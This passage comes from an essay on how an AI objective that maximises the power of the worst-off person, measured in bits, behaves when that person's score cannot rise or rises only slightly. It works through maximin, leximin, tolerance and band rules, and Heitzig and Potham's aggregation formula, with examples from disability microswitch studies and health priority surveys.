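None of these studies measured power in bits, and their results are hard to convert. Suppose a switch plays ten seconds of music. On Heitzig and Potham's 2025 score, someone who can use it to have music or quiet, whichever they want, has 1 bit of power. Someone who presses it whether or not they want music has 0 bits, the same as before they had the switch. Both may press often, so a high response rate doesn't show which score a person would get.

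In the second baseline of Lancioni and colleagues' studies, participants responded less when the music stopped coming, which means that they were sensitive to the results of their actions. But the studies did not measure how reliably participants could get quiet when they wanted it. As with the two buttons earlier, a second option raises a person's score only if they choose reliably enough.

The 2022 study doesn't fill this gap, because both of a participant's switches gave the same kinds of reward. The second switch made it easier to get music on a day when one movement was uncomfortable, but it added no new outcome. A more informative test would connect one switch to music and the other to a vibrating cushion, then swap them. If the person changed switches to keep getting the one they liked, researchers could estimate how reliably the person got it. Researchers would still need some independent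 sign of what the person wanted at that moment, which is hard to find for someone who cannot say.

The sessions were also short. A switch that works perfectly for five minutes in a quiet room, with a research assistant present, adds little to a person's power over the course of a day if they can't use it afterwards.

### Two ways to misjudge someone

A system can wrongly conclude that a person's power cannot be raised. This mistake tends to go unnoticed, because someone who never gets a switch never presses one, and so is still recorded as controlling nothing. Avoiding it is often inexpensive. The equipment in the 2022 study cost about $550 and more than one person could share it, and the researchers needed 4 to 12 sessions to find movements that each participant could use. The 2025 equipment cost about $850. A system that ruled people out because of a diagnosis or an IQ of 40 would save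 very little and would miss people like the participants in these studies.

The opposite mistake is to keep devoting resources to someone who cannot gain more control. This is hard to avoid because no test proves that a person has no hidden ability. Suppose doctors think there is a 30% chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands, and they use a test that detects 38% of patients who can and never gives a false alarm. One negative result lowers the chance to 21%, three lower it to 9%, and ten lower it to about 0.4%, but no number of negative results lowers it to zero. These figures also assume that each test is independent of the others. A patient who is deaf will fail every test with spoken instructions, so the tenth negative result may add almost nothing to the first.

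If the worst-off person has absolute priority, a small remaining chance of giving a patient more control could justify another scan, no matter how many other people the money could have helped. This depends on how the rule treats very small gains. Repeated tests can also harm the patient through transport, noise and handling, and they take time that carers could have spent on comfort, which matters even to someone who will never control anything.

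A system therefore needs a limit on how much it will spend looking for hidden abilities. The studies cannot determine that limit, because it depends on what else the money could be used for. They do suggest that trying a different movement, reward or kind of instruction is likely to reveal more than repeating a test that has already failed. A decision to stop looking should also be open to revision, because people recover and equipment improves. For example, the patients with ALS who learned the new switch had all lost the use of an earlier one.

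## What maximin does when the lowest score cannot rise, or can rise only slightly

A failed test never fully proves that someone's power cannot be raised, so a system must act on its best guess about who is in that position. Under maximin, a tiny change in that guess can change everything the system does.

### When every option ties

Suppose one person, A, has the lowest score the measure allows, whichever option the system chooses. A's score is then the population's minimum under every option, so maximin ranks all the options equally, including those that waste every resource.

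Maximin gives a little more guidance if people can score lower than A. Options that leave everyone at or above A's score still tie, but any option that pushes someone below it ranks worse. This protection is weaker when A's score is lower. If the worst-off person were the passive onlooker described earlier, with 5.65 bits, a system following maximin would avoid cutting anyone to 5 bits, but it would rank cutting everyone else from 98 bits to 6 no lower than leaving them at 98. If A has zero channel capacity, nobody can score lower, so maximin protects nobody.

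When plans tie, a planner still has to choose one, and it might return the first it found or pick at random. In practice exact ties will be rare, because the system works with estimates. If its estimate of A's score is a millionth of a bit higher under one plan, it will choose that plan, and an estimation error will determine what happens to everyone else. Any other term in the objective would also decide between tied plans, so even a tiny penalty for using electricity would make doing nothing the best plan.

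A system that learns by trial and error has a different problem. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the system makes an action more likely if it earned more than the average reward, and less likely if it earned less. When every action earns the same reward, the system learns nothing and keeps the habits it started with, apart from random drift. Developers could easily miss this in testing if everyone in their small simulated worlds had power that could be raised. A system might learn to fetch keys and open doors in such a world, then stop improving once the people it served included someone in a permanent coma.

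### Six units of help

Suppose a system has six units of help to share among four people, and can divide the units into fractions. A, B, C and D start with scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5 bits. A unit given to B, C or D raises that person's score by one bit. The table shows how a system following maximin would share the units, depending on how much A gains from each unit.

| A's gain per unit | Units for A | Units for B | Units for C | Units for D | Lowest final score |
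|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 3.33 bits |
| 0.5 bits | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 bits |
| 0.001 bits | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 bits |
| Nothing | any | any | any | any | 0 bits |

If A benefits as much as everyone else, the result is reasonable. A, B and C all end up with 3.33 bits, and D, who already has 5, gets nothing. As help becomes less useful to A, the system gives A more of it, because it takes more units to bring A up to the others' level. Once A gains a sixth of a bit per unit or less, A gets all six units. But when help stops working for A, every split scores the same, and so does leaving the units unused.

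A score of 0.006 bits is very little power. In terms of channel capacity, it is roughly what A would have if each of two movements was meant to switch on a different lamp, and the right lamp came on 54.6% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. The same six units could have taken B from two options to 128. A would need 1,000 units to catch up with B, so a system with fewer than that would give them all to A. Leximin would use B's score to decide the last row of the table, but it would give A all six units in the row above.

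### When help might work

A small chance of success can have the same effect as a tiny gain. Suppose each unit used on A adds one chance in a thousand of finding a movement that can work a switch, which would give A one bit. Suppose also that the system maximises the expected minimum, which is the average of the lowest score across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Using all six units on A raises the expected minimum by 0.006 bits, while using them on anyone else doesn't raise it at all, so A gets all six again.

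Uncertainty about A's condition gives an odder result. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that A would gain a full bit from each unit, as B would, and that otherwise A gains nothing. If A gains nothing, the minimum is zero whatever the system does, so only the unlikely case affects which option is best. The system therefore shares the units as in the first row of the table, as if A were certain to benefit. Any probability above zero gives the same result, because it multiplies the value of every option equally.

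The same would happen with the unresponsive patient described earlier, who became less likely to have a hidden ability with each failed test. If the patient would benefit either fully or not at all, a system that maximised the expected minimum would give them as much help after ten failed tests as before the first.

A designer could instead have the system calculate each person's expected score and maximise the lowest. A's expected score would then rise by 0.001 bits per unit, and A would get all six units. Or the system could assume the worst about A, and then every option would tie. "Maximise the lowest score" could mean any of these calculations, and none of them divides the units sensibly when A is very unlikely to benefit.

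### Arrow's and Harsanyi's objections

Economists noticed this weakness long before anyone considered building maximin into software. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities in wealth and position are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, objected that maximin lets any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweigh any loss to someone better off, provided the loss doesn't push the second person below the first. In his example, maximin would apparently require a society to adopt medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if the procedures cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty.

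Arrow also considered someone who can't get much pleasure from anything because of physical or psychological limitations. That person may well be the worst off, and if so, their position determines how society distributes income, even though extra income does little for them. If we replace pleasure with power, this person is A in the third row of the table.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave two examples that are closer to the cases here. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would live several more months with treatment. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires treating the patient with cancer, as the less fortunate of the two, whereas common sense favors treating the one who could recover.

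In the other example, a society has money left over after meeting everyone's material needs, and can't divide it. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and an all-consuming interest in it, or train someone with a severe cognitive impairment, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle favours the training. Harsanyi then imagined an extremely expensive treatment that would improve one impaired person's condition very slightly but deny higher education to many others. The principle would still require the treatment, however many people lost their education and however badly they wanted it.

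The antibiotic example is weaker than it looks. Whichever patient goes without the drug will presumably die of pneumonia, so if the doctor compares how much longer each will live, the lowest result is the same either way and maximin ranks the two choices equally. It favours the patient with cancer only if the doctor decides who is worst off before treatment and then does the most for that person. In the education example, maximin favours the training, because the impaired person is worst off whichever way the money goes and the training raises their position a little.

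Harsanyi assumed that the training could achieve only trivial improvements. The microswitches described earlier gave people with profound disabilities control over something they enjoyed, and many societies could afford both the switches and the mathematics. Real conflicts may therefore be rarer than his example suggests. But once a system had provided all the inexpensive help, maximin would still require it to provide the very expensive help.

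According to Harsanyi, Rawls accepted such implications and defended them with Kant's principle that people should never treat one another merely as means. Rawls thought that a society that passes over the worst-off person because others would benefit more treats that person as a means to the others' good. Harsanyi replied that a society does not use someone by declining to spend money on them. He added that even on Rawls's broader interpretation of the principle, it would be worse to sacrifice one person's very important need to another's minor one. Harsanyi seems right about this, because although the impaired person has a claim to be considered, it is hard to see why the mathematician's claim should count for nothing beside it.

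### Whether Rawls's reply works for an AI system

Rawls (1999) raises this objection himself in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*. He admits that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. Part of his answer is that real societies don't face such choices. Equal liberties and fair opportunity limit what a society may do, and the higher rewards of the better-off presumably cover the costs of training or meet organisations' needs, and so benefit everyone.

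Rawls used the term close-knittedness for the assumption that everyone's prospects rise together. Arrow thought it was plainly false, since a government can cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and maximizing total satisfaction would lead to the same policies, and there would be little point in arguing over which to use. The assumption fails by definition for someone whose score cannot be raised, because nothing that happens to others changes that score. A maximin objective on its own also lacks the other principles Rawls relied on to rule out extreme choices.

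Rawls also answers that the principle is meant for judging what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions, from the standpoint of broad social positions. He says it is a mistake to require every transaction to be just in isolation. He contrasts this use of the principle with "allocative justice", where someone divides a fixed stock of goods among particular people with known needs, who did not produce the goods together and have no prior claims to them. In that case, he says, it is natural to share the goods according to people's desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction.

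In a postscript, Harsanyi quotes a shorter version of this answer, published in 1974. In it, Rawls called maximin "a macro not a micro principle" that does not tell a doctor how to treat patients or a university how to treat students. Harsanyi thought this inept. He pointed out that a country must also decide whether to give priority to several hundred thousand patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill, and asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply.

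This does not quite answer Rawls, who was distinguishing institutions from individual decisions, not large groups from small ones. But a national policy on medical treatment looks a lot like an institution. Gibson (2021), in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, defends Rawls's distinction but finds it unclear whether health services belong to the basic structure. Some philosophers include in the basic structure any institution with profound and pervasive effects, while others include only those backed by the coercive power of law. An AI system that served a whole population could meet the first test but not the second.

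Gibson is responding to the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who applies maximin to individual patients. Tännsjö argues that Rawls's theory rests on the idea that a gain to one person can't compensate another for a loss, and that this idea is about individuals. Gibson replies that this idea is not enough to establish the difference principle. He interprets the principle as a set of fair terms for people who produce things together and must be able to justify their arrangements to one another, not as a formula for dividing a stock of goods.

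If Gibson is right, a system that chooses each action by its effect on particular people's scores can't rely on Rawls's reply. The six units of help are an almost perfect case of allocative justice, and Rawls did not recommend maximin for that. (He also set severe disability aside, which is a separate move.)

A designer could try to make the system more like an institution by choosing its general rules by their effect on the least advantaged group, then having it follow them without recalculating the minimum each time. That would stop one person's score from deciding everything, but the designer would have to define the group, and a rule that maximizes the group's average would favor whoever in it is easiest to help. Suppose A and B form the disadvantaged group, with an average of 0.5 bits, and C and D form the other, with an average of 4. If A can't benefit, the rule will give all six units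 to B. This raises the group's average to 3.5 bits, but A still has nothing, while B has 7 bits, more than anyone else.

Rawls's account of when to choose by the worst possible outcome suggests another reason not to use maximin here. He thought the rule plausible when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about anything above the minimum it guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes under the alternatives. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls this rule for uncertain choices very different from maximin as a standard of fair distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later said that the rule could not justify the difference principle by itself.

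Still, his condition about the guaranteed minimum is a useful test. Suppose people had to choose a rule without knowing whether they would be A, B, C or D. If maximin guaranteed them 3.33 bits, they might well accept it and care little about getting more. They would have much less reason to accept it if it guaranteed only 0.006 bits.

### What people choose when the worst-off gain little

Researchers have often asked the public how to distribute medical treatment, but not how to distribute power. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* describes two competing principles for medical treatment. One gives priority to the treatment with the greater benefit, and the other to the patients who would be worse off without treatment. Many people seem to accept both to some degree.

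In the 1990s, Erik Nord in Norway and Peter Ubel in the United States found that people would give up some total health to prioritise the severely ill, as the systematic review *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* reports. Most of the 19 studies in an earlier review also found that the public generally favoured patients with severe disease. However, the studies defined severity differently, and the strength of the preference depended heavily on the design of the questions. *Reassessing onco-exceptionalism*, a paper on the ethics of funding cancer treatment, makes the stronger claim that the public consistently favours the severely ill even when their treatment is less effective.

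Surveys that ask the same people to choose again after changing the size of the benefit give more mixed results. In *Public preferences regarding the priority setting criteria of health interventions*, Iranian adults first allocated a budget between groups of patients who would benefit equally. Researchers then asked 491 of them to choose again, assuming that treatment worked less well for the first group and very well for the second. When the first group was the more severely ill, the odds of funding it fell by 69%. If two-thirds of people had favoured that group at first, a fall of this size would leave about 38% favouring it.

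*Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines* reports a similar exercise with 3,080 Australian adults. All else being equal, they gave higher priority to medicines for severe illness. They showed no clear preference for treatments at the end of life, and 49.7% divided the money evenly between those and other treatments. When 1,533 of them chose again between a group that would gain a little and one that would gain a lot, support shifted towards the larger gain on every criterion except end-of-life treatment.

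*The Intensive Care Lifeboat* surveyed people about which critically ill newborns should get intensive care when there is not enough for all of them. In every scenario but one, most respondents chose the infant who would benefit more. In the other scenario, the infants' life expectancy differed by only one year, and most respondents preferred to toss a coin. Larger differences in expected outcome made people more likely to choose the infant who would benefit more.

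In *Who should receive treatment?*, respondents compared two groups who both started with a quality of life of 5 out of 10. Treatment would raise one group by 3 points and the other by 1. Among the 42% who were willing to trade one group's treatment against the other's, 91.7% favoured the larger gain. This result is weaker than it looks, because more than half of respondents were unwilling to make the trade. It also can't show how much priority people would give to the worst-off, because both groups started at the same level.

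Some statements in favour of the severely ill have the opposite problem. Many participants in *Trading people versus trading time* thought that everyone with severe breathlessness should be cured before anyone with moderate leg pain. One said, "If you can't breathe you can't breathe." Curing severe breathlessness is also a much larger benefit than curing moderate leg pain, so this view may not show absolute priority for the severely ill. The same paper cites a small study by Paul Dolan and Colin Green in which people most often based their answers on the difference in benefit.

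Together, the surveys suggest that most people want to help the worst-off first when the gains are similar, but that many change their minds when the gains differ a lot. None of them involved a trade-off as extreme as six bits against 0.006. Support fell substantially in the Iranian survey when treatment was less effective, so it would probably fall further if treatment achieved almost nothing.

Public opinion can't settle what justice requires, though, and most people who answer such surveys are probably not in the position they are asked about. Respondents in the newborn survey also favoured infants with less severe disabilities. Some may have been thinking about how much each infant could benefit, but others may have placed less value on disabled lives, and a designer should not copy that judgment into an objective.

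Several health services already give extra weight to severity without giving it absolute priority. According to *Adaptation and illness severity*, Norway considers severity alongside a treatment's cost and benefit, and is willing to spend more on a severely ill patient for the same benefit. This extra weight can justify an expensive treatment with a modest effect, but not one with no effect, however ill the patient is.

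## How leximin passes to the next-worst-off person

When options tie under maximin, leximin compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on until the scores differ. This solves the problem of a person whose score is exactly the same under every option, but not that of a person whose score can rise by a thousandth of a bit.

### Comparing sorted lists

To compare two options, write down everyone's score under each and sort both lists from lowest to highest. Let x(k) be the kth-lowest score under option x. In the definition that Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, use, option y beats option x if there is some position k where

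y(k) > x(k), and y(j) = x(j) for every j < k.

Two options tie only if their sorted lists are identical. Who has which score doesn't matter, so (0, 5, 2) ties with (2, 0, 5). If the sorted lists differ, the first difference, counting from the lowest score, decides which option is better, regardless of any higher scores. So (0, 2, 3) beats (0, 1, 1000).

Amartya Sen set out this extension of maximin in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Rawls included a version in *A Theory of Justice* a year later as the "lexical difference principle". According to *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* (Shenoy and Martin, 1983), Rawls's version works the same way but compares a representative person from each social position, not every individual.

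Rawls did not expect to need leximin's later steps often. Shenoy and Martin point out that he assumed close-knittedness, meaning that everyone's prospects rise together, to avoid ties under maximin. That assumption fails for a person whose power cannot be raised, so the later steps are essential here.

### Why a person with a fixed score drops out

An equivalent rule counts how many people have each score under the two options, starting from the lowest score. At the first score where the counts differ, the option with fewer people at that score wins, because the two sorted lists match below it and that option's list moves on to a higher score sooner.

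Leximin ranks (0, 1, 4, 4) above (0, 1, 1, 6). Both have one person at 0, but (0, 1, 4, 4) has only one person at 1 instead of two.

Now add a person who has the same score, s, under both options. The number of people at s rises by one under each option, so the differences between the counts don't change and the same option wins. Removing such a person doesn't change the result either, and we can remove any number of them one at a time. A million people in permanent comas, each with the same score under every option, would therefore not affect how leximin ranks the options for everyone else.

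Economists call this property separability. Maximin lacks it. It ranks (5, 5, 5) above (1, 3, 5), but ties them if we add a person with 0 bits to both. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, notes that for some philosophers, rejecting separability is what distinguishes egalitarians, who care about the gaps between people, from prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse-off whatever the gaps. On the egalitarian view, one person's zero could be a reason not to raise everyone else's power, which would be a strange reason for a system meant to protect human power to withhold help.

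The proof requires the score to be exactly the same under both options. If someone at the floor can't gain but can still lose, leximin protects them from that loss before considering anyone else. On Heitzig and Potham's 2026 score, a person with no influence scores higher when their surroundings are more predictable, so they would not drop out of the comparison. If they were worst off, leximin would prioritize making their surroundings more predictable over giving anyone else real choices.

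### Freezing one level at a time

A common method for finding the best option under leximin, which Hartman and colleagues say researchers have independently proposed many times, works in rounds:

1. Find the highest level that everyone can reach at the same time.
2. Find the people who cannot go above that level without pushing someone else below it, and freeze them there.
3. Repeat for everyone else, without letting frozen people fall below their levels.
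4. Stop when everyone is frozen.

*Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) says that one of the first uses of leximin was to share bandwidth fairly in computer networks. Here the resource to share is the six units of help from before. A, B, C and D start with 0, 1, 3 and 5 bits, and each unit raises B, C or D by one bit.

| Round | If A gains nothing | If A gains 0.001 bits per unit |
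|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze A at 0 | Freeze A at 0.006 |
| 2 | Freeze B, C and D at 5 | Freeze B at 1 |
| 3 | | Freeze C at 3 |
| 4 | | Freeze D at 5 |
| Final scores | (0, 5, 5, 5) | (0.006, 1, 3, 5) |

In the first case, no one can raise A, so the method moves on with all six units left. Four go to B and two to C, which brings both level with D. This is a sensible result in a case where maximin gave no answer. In the second case, getting everyone as high as possible means giving all six units to A in the first round, which leaves nothing for the later rounds.

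### The jump at zero

Giving A 0.006 bits leaves B four bits and C two bits below what they could have had, so B has two options instead of 32. A would still get everything if each unit gave A only a millionth of a bit. The allocation changes only when A's gain is exactly zero, and then it changes completely.

Leximin is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the values can reverse its preference. Abernethy and colleagues illustrate this with the lists (ε, ε, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3). Leximin prefers the first list for every positive ε, however small, because its lowest value is higher. At ε = 0, the lowest values tie, so leximin compares the next-lowest values and prefers the second list.

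As with maximin, a tiny error in an estimate can change the outcome. Wrongly estimating a slight loss for the worst-off person can do as much harm as wrongly estimating a slight gain. Suppose A starts with 0.01 bits, can't gain, and seems to lose 0.001 bits for every unit spent on someone else, perhaps because the activity makes the ward noisier. Leximin would then leave all six units unused.

A designer could build in an exact zero, for instance by using a model in which A has no actions. A would then drop out, as in the proof. But this assumes that A can't be helped, and if A's low score is only a measurement floor, the system will never detect the mistake.

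Diana, Gill and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they applied leximin to prediction errors in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021). They wanted a model that minimises the error for the group it serves worst, then for the next-worst group, and so on. In their example, one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has slightly over 50%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule requires the first model. But if the designers slightly overestimate the lowest achievable worst error, they can mix the two models equally, which gives error rates of just over 50%, 25% and 25%. An arbitrarily small mistake about the first group's error therefore raises the third group's error from 0% to 25%.

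Abernethy and colleagues examined when errors in the calculation itself do this kind of damage. They proved that the rounds method is stable if the achievable lists of scores form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. A stable method's result approaches the true answer as the calculation becomes more precise. The six-unit example has this shape, but it needs extreme precision. If the calculation falls short by 0.001 bits on A's score, a whole unit moves from A to B.

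The theorem also takes the achievable scores as given, so it does not cover errors in estimating A's gain. It may not hold if the shape has curved sides, which is likely for scores in bits because they are logarithms. In Abernethy and colleagues' curved example, the best list is (0, 0, 1), but the method can return a list whose highest score is only 0.75, however small the error it allows.

### Ignoring small differences

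An obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties. Suppose the system ignores differences smaller than 0.004 bits and must choose among three plans for the six units.

| Plan | Units for A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 0.003 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 0.006 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

P beats Q because A's scores count as tied and B does better under P. Q beats R for the same reason. But A scores 0.006 bits higher under R than under P, which is too large a difference to count as a tie, so R beats P. The ranking is circular, so a system that kept switching to the better plan would never stop.

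With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, P would win. But if A gained 0.002 bits per unit instead of 0.001, the same circle would come back. Ignored losses can also add up. A daily loss of 0.004 bits to the worst-off person would total almost 1.5 bits in a year, so the tolerance should apply to long-term plans, not to each decision separately.

Hartman and colleagues found a related problem while studying software that can only find approximate answers. Suppose two people share one unit, and the exact solution is half each. If the software returns 0.49 as the highest level both can reach, either person could still have 0.51 while the other has 0.49. The rounds method therefore freezes nobody and may run forever.

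It is hard to define a good approximate answer under leximin. Suppose the best list of scores is (1, 2, 3) and we allow an error of 10%. We might accept (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), since each score is within 10% of the best. But if (0.9, 1,000, 1,000) is also available, it is far better and has the same lowest score. We could instead require the second score to be at least 90% of the highest second score possible once the first is allowed to fall to 0.9. That minimum would be 900, which rules out even the exact solution, (1, 2, 3), because its second score is only 2.

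Under Hartman and colleagues' own definition, y substantially beats x if y's score at some position is higher by more than the allowed error and none of y's earlier scores is lower than x's. An answer is good enough if nothing substantially beats it, which is always true of the exact solution. They also give a different algorithm that always finishes. If the software's answer at each step is at most ε too low, the algorithm's final list is good enough with the same allowed error ε, however many people there are.

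This definition avoids the circle by leaving some pairs unranked. With an allowed error of 0.004 bits, R substantially beats P, but there is no winner between P and Q or between Q and R. Q and R are therefore both acceptable, and the system needs another rule to choose between them. If it picks the option with the higher total, it chooses Q. Without R, P becomes acceptable again and wins on the total. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on whether R is available, even though the system would not choose R.

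Many theorists consider this kind of dependence irrational. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne discuss a condition called alpha, which forbids it by requiring that an option permissible in a larger set stay permissible in any smaller set that contains it. Two of them accept alpha and the third rejects it.

### Rounding scores into bands

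Rounding avoids both circular rankings and rankings that depend on rejected options. In a footnote, Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule with evenly spaced thresholds. It prefers the option with fewer people below the lowest threshold. If the options tie, it compares them at the next threshold, and so on. If they tie at every threshold, it compares the sums of everyone's scores, with extra weight for lower ones.

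With thresholds one bit apart, this rule gives (0, 5, 5, 5) in the six-unit example whether A gains nothing or 0.001 bits per unit. A stays below the first threshold in either case, so the units go to B and C. Rounding also helps a system that learns from a single reward number, because it sets a minimum difference between possible scores. Hartman and colleagues note that with such a minimum, a formula can turn each list into one number that reproduces leximin, though no formula can do so in every problem.

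However, the jump has only moved. If A started at 0.998 bits, two units would take A to the first threshold, and the rule would give A both before giving anyone else any. The rule can also rank a transfer from someone with more to someone with less as a change for the worse. Suppose two people have 0.2 and 1.1 bits, and 0.2 bits are moved from the second to the first. They now have 0.4 and 0.9 bits, which is more equal with the same total, but the rule ranks this as worse because two people are below the first threshold instead of one. This violates the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which such a transfer is an improvement. Fleurbaey and colleagues call the principle completely uncontroversial for anyone who gives priority to the worse-off.

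Wide bands are also worst for the people the objective is supposed to protect. Suppose someone with no power gains lamps, and each of two movements switches on the right lamp 75% of the time. Their channel capacity rises from zero to about 0.19 bits. With one-bit bands, that is still below the first threshold, so the gain would count only if the options tied at every threshold. Much narrower bands would give this gain priority, but would also bring back the disputes over tiny gains.

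### Priority for a group

Rawls thought of the least advantaged as a group rather than as the single worst-off individual. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that he wanted to add up the prospects of the group's members, who might be everyone with less than half the median income. If A and B both belonged to the group, B's four bits might outweigh A's 0.006 bits.

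Tungodden and Vallentyne show that most ways of defining the group lead almost all the way back to leximin. Suppose the group is everyone below the average, and an option is better if it benefits someone in the group without harming anyone else in it. Can (1, 5, 10) be better than (2, 2, 10)? The second person is in the group both times and would have much more under the first option. But consider two further options:

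- (1.2, 11, 11) is better than (1, 5, 10), because everyone gains.
- (1.5, 2, 2) is better than (1.2, 11, 11), because only the first person is below average in either, and that person gains.
- (2, 2, 10) is better than (1.5, 2, 2), because the first person gains and nobody loses.

If the ranking has no cycles, (1, 5, 10) can't be better than (2, 2, 10). The argument works for any group defined by a fraction of the mean or median, as long as the group includes the worst-off person. It always relies on an option in which that person is the only member.

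Tungodden and Vallentyne avoid this problem by setting the cutoff a fixed amount above the lowest score. Their rule adds up everyone's scores, ignoring the part of any score above the cutoff, and uses full totals only to break ties. With a cutoff five above the lowest score, (1, 5, 10) counts as 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 and (2, 2, 10) as 2 + 2 + 7 = 11, so the first ranks higher. In the six-unit example, (0, 5, 5, 5) ranks above (0.006, 1, 3, 5), by 15 to 9.006.

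But this rule has a flaw in large populations. Suppose another 1,000 people have 10 bits each. Giving A all six units raises both the lowest score and the cutoff by 0.006 bits. Each of the 1,000 now counts for 0.006 bits more, although nothing about their lives has changed. The total rises by 6.006, while spending the six units on B and C raises it by only 6, so the rule again gives everything to A.

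Using the same cutoff for both options in a comparison would fix this, and Tungodden and Vallentyne think it more plausible anyway, but it makes the rankings circular again. With a cutoff two above the lowest score in either option, (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) beats (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4), which beats (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), which beats (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3). They could not find a rule of this kind that avoids circles and differs substantially from leximin, and they could not prove that none exists.

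A cutoff at the same absolute level for everyone avoids all these problems, but people below it still have strict priority over people above it. If the cutoff were 3 bits, B would get the two units needed to reach it, and the other four would go to A, who would gain 0.004 bits.

### Adding up gains when the worst-off are unaffected

These repairs keep failing for a reason that goes beyond their details. Fleurbaey and colleagues asked whether any ranking could give the worst-off strong priority and still let large gains to many people outweigh a tiny loss to one. They considered four conditions:

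- **Priority:** for any gain to a worst-off person, there is a loss small enough that imposing it on all the best-off people still makes things better, however many of them there are.
- **Aggregation:** a small enough loss to one person, together with large enough gains to everyone else, makes things better.
- **Replication:** copying every person the same number of times does not change which of two options is better.
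- **Acyclicity:** the ranking contains no circles.

No ranking satisfies all four, even if priority applies only between very poor and very rich people and aggregation applies only in populations above a certain size.

Their illustration has 500 people, of whom 100 have nothing and 400 have 200 units of benefit each. Suppose that priority favours giving one poor person 3 units even though each rich person loses 1. After this is done once for every poor person, the poor have 3 units each and the rich have 100. But with just five people, by aggregation, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) may well be better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), because one person has 3 units less and four people have 100 more each. If so, the same holds when these five people are copied 100 times, which makes the original distribution of 500 better than the final one. Since the final one came from 100 successive improvements,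 the ranking is circular.

Leximin avoids the circle by giving up aggregation, while a rule that gives the worst-off a large but limited weight avoids it by giving up priority. The band rule still works if priority applies only to gains above a minimum size, but Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that adding the Pigou-Dalton principle again makes the conditions impossible to satisfy together.

An unraisable person seems to offer a way around this result. The priority condition applies only when a worst-off person gains. If A alone is at the floor and A's score can't change, the condition never applies, and the system can add up everyone else's gains without violating it. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a rule that deliberately does something similar. It uses leximin for people below a line and breaks ties by adding up everyone's scores, with extra weight for lower ones. When nothing changes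 below the line, large gains to many people above it can outweigh a small loss to one.

While A is present, the priority condition does not protect B, because B is never the worst off. A system could take most of B's power to give tiny gains to a great many well-off people and still satisfy the condition. Separability requires the system to rank the options as if A were not there whenever A's score is fixed. B then counts as the worst-off person, so the priority condition protects B. The conflict with aggregation returns, but it now concerns B, who can be helped, since each unit gives B a full bit.

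## What happens when the worst-off get heavy weight but not absolute priority

An AI system can avoid leximin's jump by giving the worst-off a large but limited weight, so that big gains to others can outweigh a tiny gain to them. Arneson gives an example in *Prioritarianism*. Dolores has been homeless and mentally ill for much of her life, and her lifetime well-being is 800. Felicity is rich and happy, with 10,000. A bowl of ice cream would give Dolores one unit of well-being or Felicity three. Arneson would give it to Dolores, but he thinks such answers depend on the numbers. Prioritarianism requires only that each further unit of well-being matter less than the last, so a designer still has to choose how quickly its value falls.

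### Heitzig and Potham's formula

Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores like this:

P = −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

Here I is a person's power in bits and ξ is the inequality-aversion parameter. The term 2^(−ξI) can be read as a penalty for each person's lack of power. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit, and 1/1,024 for someone with 10 bits. P rises as the total penalty falls. The three plans compared at the start, (1, 6, 8), (2, 3, 4) and (2, 5, 5), have total penalties of 0.52, 0.44 and 0.31, so the formula ranks them in the same order as leximin.

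Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. Some are standard, such as treating everyone alike and counting any gain as an improvement. Four others do most of the work:

- **Independence:** the ranking is separable, as leximin's is, so people with unchanged scores do not affect it.
- **Disempowerment focus:** adding a person with unlimited power does not change P.
- **Delay invariance:** discounting everyone's chances of attaining their goals by the same factor does not change the ranking.
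- **Limited trade-off:** some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who started with the same power.

Independence, with the standard axioms, means P must depend on a sum of separate contributions, one for each person. Delay invariance leaves only three possible shapes for a contribution, one of which is the plain number of bits. Under that shape and one other, a large enough gain to one person would make up for any loss to another. Limited trade-off rules out both, leaving only the penalty.

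In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe what ξ = 1 means for people with many options. If one person loses one of k options, two more options for someone else who has k will make up for it. If that other person already has 2k options, it takes five more.

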